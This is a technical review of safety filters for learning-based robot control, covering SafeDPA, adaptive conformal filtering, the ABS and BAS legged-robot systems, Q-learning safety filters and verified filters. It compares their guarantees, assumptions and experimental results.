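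The correct latent for a chair is itself unclear. The encoder was trained on a simulated drag force with two components. A chair on wheels can roll and swing, so its pull depends on its earlier motion, and two numbers may not describe it. Fine-tuning could also move the adaptation module's estimates away from the encoder's latents, which would raise ε_z even as the predictions improved.

A simpler assumption would avoid this problem, because the proof requires only E, the worst error in the predicted h. An engineer can measure that error on recorded runs without reference to any latent, but the measurement would cover only the loads in those recordings.

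Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee always applies to an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system has to work. SafeDPA's domain is the set of conditions where the prediction error stays below ε, and a user who attaches a new load cannot tell in advance whether the error will stay below that limit. The plain car's safety rate of 0.75 suggests that even familiar conditions could fall outside the domain. Xiao and colleagues report neither the ε they used on the car nor how often the program had no solution, so readers cannot tell which of the theorem's assumptions failed.

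### Error bounds for new states

Shi worked on this problem before SafeDPA in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which Xiao and colleagues cite for the difficulty of error bounds. In that paper, a drone learns to land faster and faster without crashing. Air behaves differently near the ground, and the drone must learn this effect from its own landings. Each faster landing takes it through states that are rare in the data so far.

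Liu and colleagues derive two bounds on the model's error. In the first, the average squared error on a new trajectory is at most W times a quantity that depends on the training data and the model. W is the largest ratio of a state's frequency on the new trajectory to its frequency in the data. If some state is five times as common on the new trajectory, the bound is at least five times that quantity, and if the data contain nothing like that state, the bound is useless. The second bound limits the worst error for states within a given distance of the data, using Lipschitz constants as SafeDPA's theorem does.

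Another theorem uses the model error to define a tube around the planned path, within which the drone eventually stays. The algorithm discards every candidate landing whose tube includes an unsafe state and has the drone fly the fastest of the rest. In simulation, the drone began with slow landings and moved on to faster ones. Its final landing times were shorter than those of versions based on Gaussian processes, a standard method for estimating uncertainty.

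These bounds assume that the physics stays the same and only the visited states change. A chair behind a car changes the physics, so they don't cover it. In place of the proven bound, which is hard to evaluate, the algorithm uses β times the largest standard deviation that the model predicts along the path, with β = 0.5 for a pendulum and 1 for the drone. If the errors followed the predicted normal distribution, the error at the most uncertain point would exceed this limit about 62% of the time for the pendulum and 32% for the drone.

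### Certified updates to the policy

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies the policy instead of the dynamics model. Training a policy on a new task may make it unsafe on the old one. To prevent this, the method starts with a list of every state in which some action is unsafe, such as a square next to a hole in a frozen lake. It then computes a box around the policy's parameters within which the policy provably prefers a safe action in every listed state. The policy trains on the new task as usual, but after each update the algorithm moves any parameter outside the box back to its edge.

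The certificate uses the fact that a policy's most probable action must be safe if the policy gives a state's M safe actions a total probability above M/(1 + M). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(1 + M), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, the threshold is 0.75.

After ordinary retraining for a new arrangement of holes on a four-by-four frozen lake, the policy was safe in only 10% of episodes on the old arrangement. It was safe in 60% with a common method that penalises changes to important parameters, and in 100% with SafeAdapt. All three methods learned the new task perfectly.

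The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, correct labels for the unsafe actions, at least one safe action in every listed state, a starting policy that already passes the test, and a robot that always takes the most probable action. A car with continuous position and speed doesn't meet the first requirement. More importantly, the guarantee covers only the old task. For a robot that picks up a new load, it would cover safe behaviour without the load but not with it. SafeDPA doesn't retrain its policy after deployment, so it doesn't need protection against forgetting the old task. But Xiao and colleagues list direct adaptation of the policy as future work, and a guarantee of this kind could be useful there.

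### Adjusting the filter from its own errors

The approach that most directly addresses an unseen load is to measure the error while the robot runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with a method called Adaptive Conformal Filtering. The filter uses a learned safety value to score how safe an action is, and hands control to a learned fallback policy when the score falls below a threshold. After each step, it compares the score with a new estimate based on the state the robot reached. If the scores have been too high, the filter raises the threshold.

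The designer chooses α, the target fraction of steps on which the score may be too high by more than the current allowance. With α = 0.2 and the learning rate used in one of the tests, each such miss lowers an internal setting by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious. Each step without a miss raises the setting by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. Huriot and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that the long-run miss rate approaches α, without assuming anything about what changed in the environment.

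The guarantee is correspondingly weak, and Huriot and colleagues describe it as soft. At α = 0.2, it permits about 120 misses in a 600-step run. It also concerns errors in a learned score, which may itself be wrong about physical danger. Huriot and colleagues do not certify that the fallback policy is safe.

In simulations with random disturbances to a car's steering, adapting the filter's threshold instead of keeping it fixed reduced the average number of steps with a safety value below the required level from 4.8 to 1.7 per run of about 600 steps. In a harder simulated navigation task, it reduced the number of steps with a negative safety value from 140 to 36 per 1,000 at α = 0.2. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run in that task with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one, so adapting the threshold added little to the loss caused by filtering.

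SafeDPA could adjust ε in a similar way, since it can measure the error in its last predicted h after every step. This would have helped the robot resting 0.25 from the wall. The first strong push leaves it at 0.05, and a filter that then raised ε to 0.20 could keep it from reaching the wall if the motors were strong enough. But a first push of 0.35 would have driven the robot into the wall before the filter could raise ε.

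## Safety filters that need no model of the robot's motion

SafeDPA's filter needs a control-affine dynamics model and a hand-chosen barrier function, which is manageable for a small car. A running four-legged robot receives 12 joint commands at every time step, its feet strike the ground and slip, and nobody has a formula for the states from which it can still avoid hitting a chair. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Agile But Safe* that filters assuming known dynamics or a ready-made safety certificate scale poorly to such robots.

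Shi and his co-authors therefore turned to filters that learn to estimate a single number about the robot's future, such as one that indicates whether it will crash if it carries on as it is. The filter compares this number with a threshold, so it doesn't need to predict the robot's next state. Engineers call such filters model-free, but the term describes only how the filter works on the robot. The researchers trained all three systems below in simulators, which are models of the robot's motion.

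### Agile But Safe

ABS, the system that He and colleagues built for the Unitree Go1 robot, has two policies. The agile policy runs to a goal as fast as it can, and received a penalty of 100 for each collision during training. The recovery policy has no information about goals or obstacles and only tracks a commanded velocity and turning rate. A third network estimates the reach-avoid value, which determines the policy in control. All information about obstacles comes from a depth camera, and another network turns each image into 11 distances spread over the 90 degrees in front of the robot.

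The reach-avoid value combines two functions of the state s. The function l(s) is zero or negative within half a metre of the goal and positive elsewhere, and ζ(s) is positive in a collision and negative otherwise. For a given policy, the value V satisfies

V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}},

where s′ is the next state under that policy. Suppose l is 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 over a three-step run and ζ is −1 throughout. The last state has the value −0.3, and the minimum carries it back to the first state. If the robot instead hits something in the second state, ζ is 1 there, so V is 1 there and 0.8 in the first state. The positive sign is the warning. A robot that gets stuck without touching anything also has a positive value, because l never drops to zero.

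The equation doesn't always have a single solution. For a robot standing still with l = 0.8 and ζ = −1, any V between −1 and 0.8 satisfies it. He and colleagues therefore train on a discounted version,

V(s) = γ max{ζ(s), min{l(s), V(s′)}} + (1 − γ) max{l(s), ζ(s)},

whose only solution for the stationary robot is 0.8. The exact discounted value is never lower than the true one, so it errs on the side of caution, and it approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. He and colleagues set γ to 0.999999 and trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the finished agile policy.

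With γ so close to 1, each round of updates is guaranteed to shrink the error by only one part in a million. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, criticise discounted training for tying accuracy to stability in this way. Their method takes the worst safety signal over a random number of future steps and only sometimes adds the network's own estimate of what follows. Separate parameters then control accuracy and stability. They report that, on simulated and real humanoid robots, the method estimates both the safety boundary and the remaining margin better than one-step training does.

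In ABS, the agile policy controls the robot while the estimated value is below −0.05. At or above that threshold, the system searches for the velocity command that would bring the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the value below −0.05. The recovery policy then carries out that command. The search usually takes at most five gradient descent steps. The search assumes that the robot quickly reaches the commanded velocity, which is a strong assumption at 3 metres per second.

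The gap between −0.05 and zero serves the same purpose as SafeDPA's robust margin, although no theorem determines how large it should be. Its size mattered little, with collision rates staying between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1. The labelling of crashes mattered much more. He and colleagues made ζ rise gradually over the last ten steps before a collision, and without this the collision rate was 14.7% instead of 5.7%.

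The main simulated test had eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre area, which was much more crowded than most of the training. The Lagrangian baseline is a single policy with no filter. Each row averages three training runs, with 10,000 test episodes. The speeds cover only successful episodes.

| System | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
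| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
| Lagrangian baseline | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 |

Adding the value network and recovery policy cut the collision rate by 16 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 14.2 points and successes by only 1.8. Replacing crashes mostly with timeouts is still worthwhile for a 12 kg robot running at this speed. Slowing the agile policy down would not have worked as well. A version trained with half the reward for speed averaged 2.04 metres per second, about the same as ABS, but collided in 15.5% of episodes.

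On the real robot, ABS succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and an outdoor playground. It reached 3.1 metres per second. In its one collision in the corridor, it hit an object that the ray network had failed to detect, and neither policy can avoid an obstacle missing from its input.

ABS also dodged people, a stroller and a swinging leg, although its value network was trained only with static obstacles. This works when the obstacle moves slowly enough that each moment resembles a static scene. Tairan He and colleagues warn that the robot may collide with an object that moves faster than the recovery policy can. In training, that policy's commands reached only 1.5 metres per second forward and 0.3 sideways. The camera also can't see an object approaching from behind.

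### BAS: adding estimates of the physical conditions

ABS has no adaptation module. Tairan He and colleagues considered adding a latent that summarised recent motion, but expected it to be hard for the value network to use and to become unreliable whenever control passed between policies. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both concerns with BAS, which estimates physical quantities instead of a latent. An estimator uses the last 50 steps of joint and body measurements to output the payload's mass, the friction coefficient and the shift of the centre of mass in three directions. These five numbers go to the agile policy and the value network. The recovery policy doesn't receive them and relies on domain randomisation.

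The estimator was trained only on runs in which the agile policy was in control. When the recovery policy takes over and brakes, the 50-step history mixes running and braking, a combination absent from the training data, and the estimated load may change even though the payload hasn't. This distribution shift comes at a bad time because the robot is close to an obstacle and the value network is using the estimate to determine when the agile policy can resume.

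To fix this, Zhong and colleagues run the complete system in simulation, with the value network switching between the two policies, and train the estimator further on the resulting histories, using true values from the simulator. This reduced the estimation loss from 0.570 to 0.323 and the collision rate from 3.10% to 1.11%, with almost no change in speed. Under the same varied conditions, ABS collided in 14.84% of episodes, and a version that fed RMA's latent to the value network collided in 12.51%.

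BAS depends heavily on its estimator. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the estimates with random numbers, every episode ended in a collision, whereas the collision rate of the version with RMA's latent rose only from 12.51% to 19.37%. They reasonably take this as evidence that BAS adapts more. It also means the filter offers no protection against a badly wrong estimate, because the value network receives the same wrong numbers as the policy.

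For the hardware tests, the robot had to run to a goal and back without a collision, eight times in each setting.

| Setting | BAS | ABS | RMA with Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payload | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 kg payload | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Wet grass slope | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Slippery floor and dry carpet | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 32 | 26 | 11 | 13 |

The result for ABS with a payload is surprising because He and colleagues had shown the same type of robot carrying 12 kg. Staying upright under a load is evidently much easier than steering around boxes with one. With eight trials per setting, the differences between BAS and ABS on the payload and friction tests are too large to attribute to chance, but the difference on the slope could be due to chance. The 5 kg payload was also well inside the simulator's training range, which went up to 12 kg, so this test provides little evidence about loads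 above 12 kg.

In the abstract, Zhong and colleagues claim that BAS has a collision rate 2.36 times lower than that of ABS, but 2.36 is the ratio of their successes, 26 for BAS to 11 for ABS. ABS failed 21 times and BAS 6 times, a 3.5-fold difference, so the claim understates the result.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that the value network's target, the discounted reach-avoid value, is Lipschitz continuous in the physical conditions, so a small error in the estimated payload can change the value only by a limited amount. This is useful for training a network but does not guarantee safety, because a continuous function can still have the wrong sign.

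The theorem's condition is also very hard to meet. It requires γ(1 + L) < 1, where L limits how much the robot's change of state in one time step can vary with its current state and the physical conditions. Zhong and colleagues don't give their γ, but with the value ABS uses, 0.999999, L would have to be below about 0.000001. At 50 time steps a second, a robot moving one metre per second faster travels an extra 0.02 metres per step, so L is at least 0.02 and the condition fails for any γ above about 0.98.

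### A Q-learning safety filter

ABS and BAS learn a value network for one agile policy, so a new policy needs a new network. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) wanted a filter that would work with any policy and that standard reinforcement learning software could train. They presented the paper at ICRA 2025 under a new title.

Their method divides states into unsafe ones, which are forbidden, irrecoverable ones, which are permitted but lead to an unsafe state whatever the robot does, and recoverable ones, which are all the rest. Q-learning estimates Q(x, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state x and then acting optimally. With the right reward, Q is positive when the action leaves the robot in a recoverable state and negative when it doesn't.

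The reward for each step is

- l(x), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance from the unsafe region, if the robot stays out of that region,
- −1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), if the robot enters the unsafe region at time t,
- −1, if the robot was already there.

The middle line is the new idea. Take γ = 0.99 and a robot that will inevitably crash after 100 steps. A fixed penalty of −100 is discounted to −36.6 at the start. The robot can collect up to 63.4 in discounted reward before the crash, so the total may be as high as 26.8, which makes the starting state look safe. With the scaled penalty, the crash adds −273, which is discounted to −100, so the total is at most 63.4 − 100 = −36.6. The total is negative whenever the crash happens, because the growth of the penalty cancels the discount and the discounted rewards before the crash always add up to less than 100.

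The drawback is that the penalty grows quickly, reaching about 15,000 at step 500, and a network has to fit such numbers alongside rewards of less than 1. Sue and colleagues limit the length of an episode to keep the penalty finite, so a crash that would happen after the episode ends is never penalised.

The filter allows the policy's proposed action a if Q(x, a) is above a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the action with the highest Q instead. In theory, the threshold is zero. By the theorem, with the optimal Q-function, a robot in a recoverable state always moves to another recoverable state.

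The printed proof wrongly treats the reward for stepping into an irrecoverable state as negative. Until the robot enters the unsafe region, that reward is still l(x), which is positive. The calculation above fixes this, since the later penalty outweighs every reward before the crash. Sue and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit: the theorem doesn't cover a Q-function that a network has learned only approximately. In practice, they raise the threshold until the robot stays safe.

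They tested the filter on a simulated Dubins car, which moves forward at 1.2 metres per second and had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle. Without a filter, the policy earned an average return of 46.38 and was safe in 1.7% of episodes. With the filter and a threshold of 67.38, it was safe in every episode but its average return fell to 7.08. A Lagrangian method and a policy trained with a large fixed penalty were also safe in every episode, with returns of 2.84 and −2.10. The loss of return is to be expected, because this filter picks the safest action available, even if it leads away from the goal, while SafeDPA's picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Sue and colleagues warn that always picking the safest action can leave a robot deadlocked.

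The same filter also worked with policies it had not been trained with. It kept three of the four safe in every episode, including one that acted at random, and kept the fourth safe in 98.8% of episodes.

The hardware test used a soft silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. The coils have no active cooling, so the limb keeps responding to a command after the current stops. This behavior is far from SafeDPA's control-affine dynamics. Sue and colleagues recorded random movements, fitted a simulator to them and trained the filter in it. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half of the 30 degrees that the limb was allowed to bend. With the threshold at 90, every filtered movement they show stayed within the limit, but they call the resulting filter very conservative. They don't say how many runs they made. The network's inputs included the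 bending angles and their speeds but not the time, so it couldn't fully represent a penalty that depends on time.

### Verifying a filter after training

Other groups have since tried to provide the missing guarantee. None of Shi's papers after BAS mentions another safety filter in its title, and most are about humanoid robots, according to the papers listed in dblp's *Guanya Shi* up to February 2026.

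Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, address the same problem as Sue and colleagues, whose filter they cite. Their group includes Changliu Liu, a co-author of ABS. They train a Q-function and then use a solver to search for counterexamples. A counterexample is a state and action that the Q-function rates as safe even though the state is forbidden or the next state has no action rated safe. If the solver finds one, they train on it and search again. If the solver proves that none exists, the filter is safe for every state it accepts. This worked on four simulated tasks, including a robot arm, whereas a standard network's safe region shrank to nothing during the process. However, the networks had only 3 to 6 inputs, and the solver needs the equations of motion to compute the next state.

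Verifying the filter in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a model. Like SafeDPA's filter, it solves a quadratic program at each step, but reinforcement learning chooses the numbers in the constraints directly, without a dynamics model. This structure lets a single optimisation problem use a model to search all starting states in a region, and all proposed actions, for the worst next state. If that state is inside the region, the filter is safe forever.

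This certificate assumes linear dynamics with known matrices. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the filter had no violations, even with noise under which an ordinary neural network filter had violations in 9.56% of steps. But the cart's dynamics are nonlinear, and Yin and colleagues don't report computing the certificate for any of their systems.

If the robot has a safe way to stop, a filter can instead use rollouts, which simulate the robot's motion forward to check whether it can come to a safe halt. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares rollouts with learned value functions and finds that, for a simulated car, only the rollouts give a provably valid filter. On a real robot, a rollout would have to predict the motion before it happens, which again requires a model of how the robot moves under the current load and friction.
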